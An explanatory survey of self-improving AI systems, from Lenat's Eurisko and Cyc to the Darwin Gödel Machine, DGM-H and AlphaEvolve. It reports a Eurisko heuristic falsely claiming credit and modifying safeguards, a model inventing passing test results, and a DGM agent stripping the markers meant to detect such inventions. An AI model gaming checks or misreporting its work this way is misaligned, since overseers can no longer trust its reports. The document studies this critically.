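Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) explains why. AM stored the definition of each concept as a small program in Lisp, a programming language with roots in mathematical logic. The definition of "set of sets", for example, checks that something is a set and that each of its elements is too. By replacing "set" with "list" throughout, AM could get the definition of "list of lists", also a good concept, without understanding what it was doing. Elementary mathematical ideas are so short in Lisp that a small change to the text of one often produces another. Once AM's definitions grew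 from a couple of lines to half a page, such changes mostly produced nonsense.

Heuristics had this problem from the start, because many had a condition or an action that filled more than a page of Lisp. In Eurisko, Lenat solved it by splitting each heuristic's "if" and "then" slots into many smaller ones, including a quick test of whether the heuristic might be relevant, a slower test of whether it is, and separate slots for the conjectures it makes and the concepts it defines. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and small changes began to produce good heuristics again.

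This repair has to continue as long as the program keeps learning, because new fields need new kinds of slot. Eurisko created some of these itself. When designing computer chips, its slot for the parts of a device filled with dozens of entries, and Eurisko split it into separate slots for gates, wires and so on. It needed about one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found.

### Heuristics that changed other heuristics

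Eurisko also used its heuristics to change its own code. One general heuristic said that if f can often replace g and uses fewer resources, f should replace g wherever possible. Lisp has two tests for sameness. EQUAL checks whether two structures have the same contents, while EQ checks whether they are the same object in memory, which is faster. Eurisko collected examples of both, found that EQ is a special case of EQUAL, and specialised its general heuristic into a new one: if you can use EQ instead of EQUAL, do so to save time. Lisp programmers follow the same advice. When Eurisko applied it to its own code, a few replacements were improvements, but most introduced bugs.

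Eurisko could also learn from a bad change. It once tried to generalise a successful heuristic by replacing "and" with "or" in its quick relevance test. The new version passed this test much more often but was never actually relevant. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. One of them, never to replace "and" with "or" in a heuristic's condition, became permanent.

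Eurisko gave every heuristic a worth of up to 1,000 points, based partly on what it had helped discover. A heuristic called H59 soon had nearly the highest possible score, and Lenat could not see why until he found that whenever another heuristic produced a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Safeguards were hard to devise because heuristics could modify any part of the program, including the safeguards. Lenat eventually made a small part of the code impossible for heuristics to modify. Any bootstrapping system that selects its own improvements by a score needs similar protection, and in Eurisko a person had to notice the problem and fix it.

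Eurisko rarely found useful heuristics. In elementary mathematics, it started with about 200 concepts and ran for about 500 hours. It considered a thousand more concepts, of which 200 proved interesting, but only 11 were valuable new heuristics. None of them was a powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat thought that mathematicians had perhaps already searched these fields too thoroughly.

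There is better evidence that learned heuristics can speed up a search. In a simulation of biological evolution, Eurisko found which changes tended to occur together in successful animals and made later mutations follow these patterns. Lenat reports that the animals improved quickly with these heuristics and hardly at all when mutations were random. But a bootstrap would have to speed up the search for better heuristics, not just for better animals, and the paper gives no measurement of that.

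### The Traveller fleets

Eurisko's most famous success was in Trillion Credit Squadron, a tournament based on the science-fiction game Traveller. Each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships, following more than a hundred pages of rules, and the fleets then fight. Tactics matter little in the battles, so the better-designed fleet usually wins. A ship has about 50 adjustable features and a fleet can contain up to 100 ships, so there are far too many possible designs to try them all.

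Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand to describe the game, along with a starting fleet of twenty large ships. This fleet was sensible because the game's designers had calculated that about twenty large ships was best. Eurisko varied the fleet and simulated battles between the versions. Each battle took between 2 and 30 minutes. Afterward, Eurisko listed the differences between winner and loser, turned them into possible design rules, and tested these on its records of earlier battles. The whole process took 1,300 hours of computing.

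Eurisko's final fleet had 96 ships, most of them small, slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical tournament battle, the first exchange of fire destroyed about 15 of Eurisko's ships and 5 of the opponent's 20. When the opponent had one ship left, Eurisko had 46. Several opponents resigned early.

Other features exploited oddities in the rules. For example, a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so that the first hit left 100 and the ship could fight as before.

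Eurisko's fleet won the 1981 tournament, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. The organisers then changed the rules to remove most of the fleet's unusual features, but a new Eurisko fleet won again in 1982. Many of the program's specific design rules had become useless by then, but its more general heuristics still worked, especially one that recommended nearly extreme solutions. This is the best evidence that Eurisko had learned something more general than one winning design.

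About every 12 hours of computing time, Lenat read through Eurisko's results, deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He credited the win 60% to himself and 40% to Eurisko, and thought neither could have won alone. By his account, Eurisko produced all the innovative designs and identified most of them as important, while he identified the rest and removed errors that would have wasted a lot of time.

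The 60% figure is only Lenat's impression, and he doesn't report a run without his help for comparison. Still, the division of labour resembles Pitrat's with CAIA, where the program worked for long periods and a person decided which results to keep. Lenat warned that the fleets were unlikely to teach anyone much about real naval design. Eurisko had found loopholes in a simulation, as H59 had in the scoring system, but using them was a legitimate way to win the tournament.

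### The dispute over AM

Other researchers had trouble working out what AM did. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used it as a case study of a general problem in AI research. They objected that researchers built large, impressive programs without clearly stating the theory behind them, so nobody could build on the work. They found AM's performance impressive but its techniques obscure.

Lenat agreed with the general point and conceded much of the detail, but maintained that the control loop worked as described. He conceded, for instance, that his thesis had listed 243 heuristics while the program contained about 150, because he had sometimes coded several together as one large block. If some of the rules were large programs, it is hard to tell whether a few simple rules led AM to the primes.

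Lenat originally credited AM's discoveries to its heuristics. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), he and John Seely Brown gave much of the credit to Lisp, using the argument about short definitions that Lenat had made in 1983. This account makes AM's success less impressive, and Lenat had written that year that, seen in this light, it looked like a fluke that AM worked.

This partly answers the criticism by explaining a poorly understood success with a definite claim that a discovery program does well only while small changes to its representations tend to produce meaningful results. The claim also explains why the first version of Eurisko failed and the later one did better. But Lenat admitted that the reasoning was somewhat circular, since he had derived his conditions for success from the same programs they were supposed to explain. He said that only work in new fields could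 test them.

Haase (1987) accepted in *Discovery Systems* that Lenat had found a real constraint on programs like AM. He also observed that AM had not fulfilled its apparent promise and that no generation of automated super-mathematicians had followed.

### What the recovered programs show

For decades nobody could check Lenat's results, because he did not release Eurisko's source code. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, complained that nobody had reproduced the results or even seriously tried. Its author read Lenat's papers for half an hour and still could not work out what Eurisko's main loop looked like.

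Lenat had said he had no copies of the code, but it turned up shortly after his death. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame describes noticing in November 2023 that Lenat's thesis named AM's files and invited readers to steal them. A search for those names led to an archive of Stanford's old computers, where Lenat's files had been password-protected while he was alive. The files included AM, Eurisko and material on Traveller.

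Another programmer soon got Eurisko running with almost no changes. seveno4's *EURISKO* gives instructions for running the program on a modern computer with Medley Interlisp, a revived version of the Lisp system Lenat used.

The recovery shows that Eurisko existed as a working program, which some people had doubted. It doesn't yet confirm the results, because neither account reports that anyone has repeated the 500 hours of mathematics or evolved a winning fleet. The recovered version may also differ from the one that won the tournaments, because Lenat did that work on Xerox machines, whose files are probably lost. Even an exact copy wouldn't include the contribution of the person who went through Eurisko's results every morning.

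### Cyc and the decision to enter knowledge by hand

Lenat had already suggested another remedy for AM's limits in 1979, when he wrote that the designer should nearly always add more knowledge by hand. A person could teach AM a new concept in a couple of hours, he argued, whereas the program would probably waste much more of its own time discovering and mastering it. Interviewed for WIRED's *CYC-O* (1994), he recalled noticing in about 1983 that a lack of common sense in programs was holding back almost every branch of AI.

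Lenat (1995) gives examples of what he thought they were missing:

- Nobody eats while asleep.
- A person's nose is normally visible, but the heart is not.
- Half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

Books rarely state commonsense facts because every reader knows them. Lenat reasoned that a program would need these facts before it could understand books, so people would have to write them in a logical language that the program could reason with. According to White_Flame, Lenat originally intended Cyc to supply knowledge to Eurisko's discovery engine.

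Lenat planned to bootstrap Cyc with knowledge entered by hand. According to an essay by Yuxi Liu quoted in *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), people would prime the "knowledge pump" with millions of facts and rules, and Cyc would then start to learn by reading texts and conducting its own experiments. In 1986 Lenat estimated that completing Cyc would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years of work, and probably twice that.

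His team began at MCC, a research consortium in Texas, and moved to a company called Cycorp at the end of 1994. Cyc contained about 1 million assertions in 1994 and 24.5 million in 2017, so it grew by an average of about 100,000 assertions a year in the first decade and a million a year afterwards. A bootstrap should produce this kind of acceleration, but it could also come from better software for entering knowledge or a change in what the team counted. More assertions also don't necessarily make a program more capable.

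Liu puts the final total at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. Lenat's higher estimate of the work was about right, but he was wrong to think that much work would be enough. Cyc ended up with about a hundred times as many assertions as the number of rules he had expected to need, though assertions and rules are not quite the same thing. Liu reports that the breakthrough Lenat repeatedly predicted never came.

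The company's own account was more optimistic, but it did not claim that Cyc had begun to teach itself. In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), a spokesman named Stewart described work with banks and financial firms. In one case, Cyc found a possible instance of insider dealing after learning from an old organisational chart that two people had once sat next to each other. It inferred that they knew each other, which is the kind of everyday reasoning Lenat wanted. But Stewart also said that when Cyc had to learn about a new business, his colleagues interviewed experts, read documents and put the knowledge into the system, as people were still doing more than thirty years after the project began.

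Liu concludes in *Cyc* that there is no evidence the system has general intelligence, and says Cycorp's secrecy made matters worse. The secrecy also keeps outsiders from fully checking either side's account. The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram was kinder. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023), he called Cyc a magnificent experiment, though he never managed to use it himself.

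In *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus defended Cyc's aim more than its method. He did not expect Cyc to replace language models, but argued that somebody still had to get machines to represent common sense and reason about it. Lenat had built Cyc on the belief that people must first enter millions of facts by hand. Language models make mistakes about everyday matters, but they have picked up a great deal of common knowledge by reading, without that step.

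## The Gödel Machine and the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Gödel Machine is a theoretical design for a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite will raise its expected reward. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber published the design in 2003, and nobody has built a practical version. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), a working system from 2025, writes new versions of its own code and scores them on programming tasks instead of requiring a proof that they are better.

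Any system that modifies itself needs a way to tell good changes from bad ones. Lenat did much of this sorting himself for Eurisko. Schmidhuber wanted a machine that could do it without human help.

### Proving that a rewrite will help

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, imagines a computer that runs for T steps and receives rewards from its environment along the way. Its goal is to maximise its utility, u, which is normally the total reward it can expect from the present step t until the end:

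u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)].

The machine starts with a program for dealing with its environment, which can be a poor one, and a proof searcher. The proof searcher works from axioms that describe:

- what each hardware instruction does to the machine's memory
- the machine's initial software, including the proof searcher itself
- what people know about the environment, such as the range of ways it might behave
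- the rewards, the costs of computing and the utility function
- ordinary arithmetic, probability theory and so on.

A program that contains a complete description of itself may sound impossible, but programmers can write programs that print their own text. The machine then works as follows:

1. While the first program deals with the environment, the proof searcher tries out many small programs that write proofs. These can extend a proof only with axioms, valid inferences and readings of the machine's own memory, so they can't introduce an invalid step.
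2. Each small program can also propose new code for the machine. The searcher looks for a proof that u would be higher if the machine switched to the new code at some time t<sub>1</sub> than if it kept its present code.
3. If it finds a proof before t<sub>1</sub>, the machine waits until then and runs the new code, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

Some of these proofs could be easy. Suppose the new code would double the speed of one part of the proof searcher. The machine only has to prove that the time saved over the rest of its lifetime is worth more than the time spent making the change. It doesn't have to calculate how much reward the change would bring.

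The machine may even replace its utility function, but it must first prove that doing so is better according to the current one. It therefore can't switch to an easier goal just because that goal would yield large rewards.

### In what sense the result is optimal

A Gödel machine accepts the first rewrite it can prove is an improvement. Schmidhuber's main theorem shows that this does not make it miss a much better one, provided that the axioms are consistent. The machine must prove that switching has higher utility than keeping the present code, which would go on searching. The utility of keeping the present code therefore already includes the value of any better rewrite it would find later. If waiting were better, the machine could not prove that it should switch.

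Suppose the machine has found a rewrite worth 10 units of reward and would find another worth 15 an hour later. It won't adopt the first if that would prevent it from finding the second. But if the first rewrite leaves the proof searcher intact, the machine can adopt it now and still find the second. The same reasoning covers all later changes, because the new code's utility includes the effects of any rewrites that code later makes.

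Each switch is optimal only relative to the utility function, the axioms and the initial proof searcher, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a useful rewrite. The theorem would still hold for a machine that found no proofs and ran its poor first program forever.

### Why the proof requirement is impractical

The logician Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A Gödel Machine must therefore ignore some real improvements. Schmidhuber replies that this should not worry us, because people can't do much either when no proof exists. But people adopt improvements without proof all the time. A programmer usually tries out a new feature and keeps it if it seems to work.

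The time needed to find a proof is a more serious problem. Schmidhuber's initial searcher divides its time among all possible proof-writing programs and gives longer programs a smaller share. In a language with K instructions, a program of length l gets about K<sup>−l</sup> of the time. If the right program has 50 instructions, chosen from a set of 10, the search would take roughly 10<sup>50</sup> times as long as running that program alone. Computer scientists call this method optimal because the factor doesn't grow with the difficulty of the proof, but the factor is far too large for any real computer. The machine could later prove that a faster searcher would be better, but it would have to find that proof with the slow one. Schmidhuber left open which useful theorems people should supply at the start to shorten the search.

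Proofs about a modern AI agent would face another obstacle, because nobody has axioms for predicting how a language model will respond to a change. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a seemingly useful tool for running tests, which may help one agent but confuse another, depending on how developers trained the underlying model.

Schmidhuber himself had used testing in the 1990s. In his "success-story algorithm", a program modified its own way of learning and periodically undid any modifications that had not led to faster reward. He considered the Gödel Machine much more powerful in theory, because such tests do not necessarily favour the best changes.

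### An archive of coding agents

The DGM begins with a single coding agent, which consists of Python code wrapped around the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent has a tool for running commands and another for viewing files and overwriting them. The DGM then repeats the following cycle:

1. It picks a parent from its archive of agents, which at first contains only the starting agent.
2. It gives another language model, OpenAI's o1, the parent's code and the record of a task the parent failed. The model proposes one general improvement.
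3. The parent makes the improvement in its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The DGM scores the new agent on a benchmark.
5. It adds the new agent to the archive if the agent runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Otherwise it discards the agent.

Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM separately on two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real problems reported in open-source Python projects, and hidden tests check whether the agent has fixed them. Polyglot covers several programming languages, and most of its tasks require writing a solution in a single file. On Polyglot, the agents used OpenAI's cheaper o3-mini to solve the tasks and Claude to modify themselves.

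The choice of a parent is random but favours agents with high scores and few children. If an agent solves a share α of the tasks and has n working children, its weight in the draw is

1 / (1 + e<sup>−10(α − 0.5)</sup>) × 1 / (1 + n).

An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. After nine children its weight falls to 0.05, about the same as a childless agent that solves 20% of the tasks. The DGM therefore keeps returning to weaker agents, in case one of them contains an idea that proves useful later. This happened on SWE-bench, where two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents.

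### The gains on SWE-bench and Polyglot

Each run produced one new agent per iteration for 80 iterations. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and from 14% to 38% on Polyglot. Across three runs on Polyglot, the DGM averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

Most of the changes were ones a good programmer might have made. For example, the starting agent could only replace whole files, but a later one could replace a particular piece of text. Other agents made several attempts at a task and asked a language model to choose the best, or took earlier attempts into account when making new ones. The best agent on SWE-bench did about as well as the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced, but worse than the leading closed-source agents.

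The SWE-bench figures may overstate how well the agents would handle new problems. Zhang and colleagues thought language models had probably been trained on the benchmark, so a model might remember a fix instead of working it out. Remembered fixes would help the starting agent too, so they probably don't explain the whole gain. The range of tasks was also narrow. The first 60 tasks the DGM used to test each promising agent all came from two projects, Django and Sphinx.

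On Polyglot, the DGM used only 50 tasks to choose among agents. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the best agent solved 38% of those tasks but 30.7% of the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about 14% on both, so the gain was 24 points on the 50 tasks and 16.5 on the full benchmark.

### How much the agents' own improvement contributed

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the DGM with one part changed or removed:

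| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best agent so far as the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent makes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, so only the latest working agent survives | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version of the DGM most relevant to bootstrapping is the one in which the starting agent makes every modification, so improved agents never help build their successors. It still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full DGM, so most of the gain came from ordinary search and bootstrapping added about 11 points.

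More direct evidence also suggests that the improved agents were better at modifying themselves. In the full DGM, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% in a control where the starting agent did all the modifying. Both versions ran for the same number of iterations, but a SWE-bench run of the control cost about $10,000, less than half as much as the full DGM. Spending more on the control might not have closed the gap, though, since its gains tapered off early.

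The improvements sometimes carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of Claude 3.5, the starting agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best DGM agent solved 59.5%. With o3-mini, the figures were 23% and 33%.

The Polyglot agent, which the DGM had developed with o3-mini, transferred much less well. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score only from 32% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6% to 36.8%. Zhang and colleagues count this as evidence that the improvements generalise, but gains of about one point are too small to show much. Both Claude models did far better than o3-mini with the starting agent, so the DGM may mostly have fixed problems specific to o3-mini.

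The agents also did better on the benchmark they had not trained for. The best SWE-bench agent solved 28.9% of Polyglot, almost as much as the agent the DGM had developed on Polyglot itself. The Polyglot agent improved the SWE-bench score only from 20% to 24.5%.

The DGM could change only the code around the language model. People chose the benchmark, wrote the instructions for o1 and set the rules for picking parents and keeping agents, and none of this changed during a run. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an agent could eventually rewrite the program that trains its own model, but they left this out because training is expensive. Most of the agents' programming ability therefore came from models that companies had already trained.

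### Higher scores without better work

Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a command and its result as ordinary text without running anything. In one case, it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none. Sakana AI, which helped build the system, explains in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the invented results then became part of the model's input, so it continued as if its code had passed the tests.

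Zhang and colleagues used the DGM to try to fix this problem. They inserted markers into the record whenever a tool ran. If the model imitated the record in its own text, it would copy the markers too, and a checking program would find them there. An agent's score, out of 2, depended on avoiding such imitations and on actually using tools.

One agent scored 1.67 without cheating. Another got a perfect score of 2 after only two modifications in its line of descent, but it had stopped adding the markers. The model could still invent results, and the checking program could no longer detect them. The agent's instructions were not to change the markers. Zhang and colleagues had also hidden the checking code from the agents, because agents cheated this way more often when they could see the code.

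The researchers discovered the trick by reading the history of code changes, much as Lenat had discovered that one of Eurisko's heuristics was claiming credit for other heuristics' discoveries. Cheating was also possible in the main SWE-bench experiment, because o1 saw the hidden tests when it proposed improvements and could have told an agent to store the answers. Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of this in the logs and code and found none.

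Requiring a proof would not have prevented the cheating. If a Gödel Machine's utility function rewarded the absence of markers, the machine might well be able to prove that removing them would raise its utility. Schmidhuber's safeguard prevents the machine from swapping its goal for an easier one, but doesn't help if people specified the wrong goal.

### How much evidence a change needs

Even a fair test can mislead, because scores depend partly on luck. Suppose an agent can solve half of all tasks of some kind. On a random sample of 60, it will often score between 43% and 57%. If a system makes dozens of agents and picks the highest scorer, it will probably pick one that scored high partly through luck.

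*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) generalizes this point. A self-modifying agent can keep enlarging the set of programs it could become. If that set grows too large relative to the amount of test data, a higher score on the data is not enough to show that a change is good.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise between proof and ordinary testing. The system can try any change but accepts one only if it passes a separate statistical test, and there is a fixed limit on the total risk of error over the system's whole life. If the limit is 5%, for example, the first decision could carry a 2.5% risk, the second 1.25%, and so on, which keeps the chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement to at most 5%. But later changes need stronger evidence and therefore more testing, and the system will reject some real improvements.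 The guarantee also covers only the chosen measure, so the test wouldn't detect an agent that removed the markers.

Some effects are also hard to test because they appear too late. Schmidhuber pointed out that measuring how a program affects a machine's total lifetime reward would use up the whole lifetime, whereas a proof could be used to predict the effect. The DGM has a milder form of this problem, since an agent with a low score can have excellent descendants.

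### Successors that change more of the procedure

Wenyi Wang, Schmidhuber and colleagues presented the Huxley-Gödel Machine in 2025. It combines the scores of an agent's whole line of descendants to estimate how productive further modifications would be (*Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, 2026). Under certain assumptions, a system with access to the true value of this measure could do everything a Gödel Machine does, but a real system can only estimate it from the descendants it has already tested. In its developers' experiments, the Huxley-Gödel Machine outperformed the DGM on SWE-bench and Polyglot, but people still designed its rule for choosing parents.

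Dream-RSI, described in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), improves the search procedure and leaves the coding agent unchanged. It uses records of earlier searches to test different ways of exploring.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) wanted a system that could also improve itself at tasks other than programming. In the DGM, an agent that gets better at the benchmark also gets better at editing its own code, because both are programming, but getting better at writing poetry probably wouldn't help an agent edit its code. Their system, DGM-H, therefore combines a "task agent", which does the task, with a "meta agent", which modifies the code of both. The meta agent can change how it analyses failures and decides what to modify, a step that people designed and the DGM couldn't change.

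They tested DGM-H on predicting whether conferences had accepted particular AI papers, and on writing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. These are the median scores on new tasks over five runs of 100 iterations:

| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| DGM, as designed for programming | 0 | 0 |
| DGM, adapted to these tasks by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
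| DGM-H with a fixed meta agent | 0 | 0.213 |
| DGM-H without an archive | 0 | 0.116 |
| Full DGM-H | 0.710 | 0.372 |

DGM-H clearly outperformed the versions that could not change their meta agent or had no archive. Its lead over the hand-adapted DGM was not statistically significant, but nobody had to adapt DGM-H by hand. The rise from 0 to 0.710 on paper decisions makes the improvement look larger than it was, because the starting agent scored 0 for giving its answers in the wrong format. Random guessing would get about half of them right.

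Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the meta agents had learned anything general about making improvements. They took meta agents from these runs, kept them fixed, and had them improve a new task agent that graded solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. The original meta agent typically made no progress in 50 iterations, while those from the earlier runs produced large gains. Another comparison showed that nearly all of the benefit came from the meta agent, not the task agent that came with it. DGM-H had also added a lasting memory and performance tracking to itself, which could help with almost any task. This is better evidence of learning how to improve than Eurisko provided. However, the new task agent also began with a score of 0 because of its output format, so part of the gain may have come from having learned to fix the format.

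Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. On Polyglot, DGM-H rose from 14% to 34% on the 50 tasks it used for selection over 80 iterations, the same number as the DGM, so being able to change more of its method didn't make it improve faster at programming tasks. The language models, tasks and scoring stayed fixed, as did the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments.

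It is also unclear when such systems would level off. The DGM's developers left open whether a longer run would have kept producing gains, and they expected the fixed language model to limit what the system could achieve. They also noted that newer models can do well on current programming benchmarks with simpler code around them. This could make some of the DGM's inventions unnecessary, though its developers think harder tasks will still require additions such as external memory and several agents working in parallel.

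## Neural architecture search and AlphaEvolve

Neural architecture search uses a program to design the structure of neural networks. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses language models to improve computer programs, including some that Google uses to train language models. Both automate one part of AI development and leave the rest to people. AlphaEvolve has sped up the training of the model it relies on, but by only about 1%, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine could change only the code around its language model.

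### A network that designs networks

The architecture of a neural network is the number and kind of its layers and the connections between them. In the mid-2010s, experts mostly designed architectures by hand, which took a lot of time. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) used a second neural network, which they called the controller, to design them.

Their main test was CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Networks for this task use filters, which are small pattern detectors that slide across a picture. A short text can describe such a network by listing the height, width and number of the filters in each layer, and the earlier layers that feed into it. The search works as follows:

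1. The controller writes a description one choice at a time, and each choice depends on the earlier ones.
2. A program builds the network and trains it on 45,000 photographs.
3. The program measures the network's accuracy on another 5,000 photographs and turns it into a reward, R.
4. Training adjusts the controller so that it makes the choices behind good designs more often. Then the cycle starts again.

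Step 4 changes the controller's adjustable numbers, θ, in proportion to

(R − b) × ∇<sub>θ</sub> log P(design),

where P(design) is the probability that the controller would write that design, and b is a running average of earlier results. The second factor is the direction in which to move θ to make the design more probable. If a design scores above the average, the controller becomes more likely to write similar ones, and if it scores below, less likely. Zoph and Le used the cube of the accuracy as the reward, so a rise from 90% to 93% counts about three times as much as a rise from 50% to 53%.

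The controller could choose among four filter heights, four widths and four numbers of filters, which makes 64 kinds of layer. A 15-layer network can therefore take about 10<sup>27</sup> forms (64<sup>15</sup>), even without counting the possible connections. The search trained 12,800 of them, 800 at a time on 800 graphics processors.

| Network | Error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Controller's design, 15 layers | 5.50% |
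| Controller also chooses how far the filters move at each step | 6.01% |
| Researchers add two layers that shrink the image | 4.47% |
| Researchers also add 40 filters to every layer | 3.65% |
| DenseNet, designed by people | 3.74% |
| DenseNet-BC, designed by people | 3.46% |

The best result beat the ordinary DenseNet by 0.09 percentage points, or 9 of the 10,000 test photographs, which could easily be luck. It lost to DenseNet-BC, though Zoph and Le did not consider that comparison exact, because DenseNet-BC uses a technique for saving parameters that they had left out. People also contributed a lot to the 3.65% result by deciding where the shrinking layers went and making the network about five times larger after the search. The result got worse in the second experiment, when Zoph and Le gave the controller more to decide.

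They also had the controller design the repeating unit, or cell, of a network that predicts the next word in a text. They measured the network by its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing between, so lower is better. Their cell reached 64.0, compared with 66.0 for the best earlier network of about the same size, and a larger version reached 62.4. By 2019, people had beaten both results with the LSTM, a cell from 1997, reaching 57.3 in a network of similar size by using better methods to stop it memorising its training text.

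Like AlphaGo Zero, the controller learns by a method that people set in advance, and the image classifiers it produces can't design anything, so the process is not a bootstrap.

### Random designs did nearly as well

Zoph and Le found that their controller clearly beat random search, both on its best designs and on the average of its top designs. Later work made this advantage look less important.

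Researchers first made the task smaller. In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017), the controller designs only two small cells, and people decide how to stack copies of them into a full network. The search still took 2,000 days of graphics-processor time. Newer methods cut this to a few days, mainly by sharing weights. They train one large set of weights that all designs use, so they can roughly score each design with little computation instead of training it separately.

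In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) tested how much the search algorithm in such methods contributed. They chose designs at random from the search spaces of DARTS, a leading method at the time. In one version, they used shared weights to score thousands of these designs. In another, they began training hundreds of them separately and repeatedly dropped the weaker ones.

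| Method | CIFAR-10 error | Word-prediction perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| DARTS | 2.76% | 55.7 |
| Random search with shared weights | 2.85% | 55.5 |
| Random search that drops weak designs early | 3.03% | 56.4 |
| Earlier, smaller random search | 3.29% | 59.4 |

The small differences at the top of the table are not reliable. When Li and Talwalkar repeated their random search with shared weights, the perplexity rose from 55.5 to 56.5. Its average error over six runs on CIFAR-10 was 2.92%, so DARTS probably had a slight advantage on images. Earlier papers had made random search look much worse by giving it very few tries, in one case a single design. Li and Talwalkar also examined 12 papers on new search methods from major conferences and could not exactly reproduce any of them from the released material.

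These results are about DARTS's search spaces, not the one Zoph and Le used, so they don't show that the original controller was useless, but they do show how much of the work people had done before any search began. In the DARTS space for images, a cell has four nodes. Each node takes two inputs and applies to each an operation from a short list that people had compiled, mostly filters of various sizes and ways of averaging or shrinking the image. People then stacked 20 cells to make the final network. The bottom row of the table is the strongest evidence of their contribution. The earlier researchers had tried only 24 random designs on CIFAR-10, and the best was within about half a percentage point of DARTS. Random choice can succeed that quickly only if good designs are common in the space, and people had made them common by choosing the operations and the layout.

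*AutoML-Zero* (2020) tried to remove this help. It starts with empty programs, changes them at random using basic mathematical operations, and keeps those that learn best on a set of tasks. On simple tasks, this process produced neural networks trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's numbers a little at a time to reduce its errors. Later programs also contained something like dropout, a technique against memorising, when the task called for it. This is impressive for random changes, but people had known all these techniques for years, so the search used computation to rediscover what the designers of narrower search spaces simply wrote down.

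This research ran from 2016 to 2020. Language models can now propose changes to a network's program without being limited to a list of permitted layers. Google DeepMind uses AlphaEvolve to improve what it calls "neural network building blocks", among many other things.

### How AlphaEvolve works

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a division of labour in which people decide what to improve and the system works out how. A user supplies a working program, which can be very crude, and marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. The user also writes an evaluator, a function that runs any version of the program and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats this loop:

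1. It picks a program from its database to improve, together with some other good ones for inspiration.
2. It puts these into a prompt with their scores and any background the user has provided.
3. A language model suggests changes, usually by naming pieces of code to replace and writing the replacements.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the changes and runs the evaluator on the new program.
5. It stores promising programs in the database with their scores.

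The first version of AlphaEvolve used two of Google's language models. Gemini 2.0 Flash was fast and supplied most of the ideas, while the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro supplied occasional better ones. To save time, AlphaEvolve can try each program on easy tests first and run the slower tests only on the programs that pass. A single evaluation can take 100 hours of computing, which AlphaEvolve spreads over many machines.

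Novikov and colleagues illustrate AlphaEvolve with an example in which it edits an image classifier. The language model increases the number of main blocks from three to six and replaces the rule that adjusts the weights during training. Zoph and Le's controller could not have made the second change, because its choices did not include the training rule.

AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, could improve only a single function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of suggestions from a language model. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines with thousands of suggestions. More importantly for bootstrapping, AlphaEvolve gets better results as its language models improve, while FunSearch gained nothing from larger ones. Improvements to Gemini can therefore make AlphaEvolve more productive, and AlphaEvolve can in turn help improve Gemini.

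### What it saved Google

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the public announcement of the system, reports several uses in Google's own computing:

- **Data-centre scheduling.** Google's system Borg decides which machine runs which job. A machine that has run out of memory may still have idle processors, and VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* explains that AlphaEvolve's new rule targets such stranded resources. It recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources on average, and Google had been using it for over a year by May 2025.
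- **Training Gemini.** A kernel is a small program that carries out one basic operation on a chip. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into blocks, which made one important kernel 23% faster and reduced Gemini's training time by 1%.
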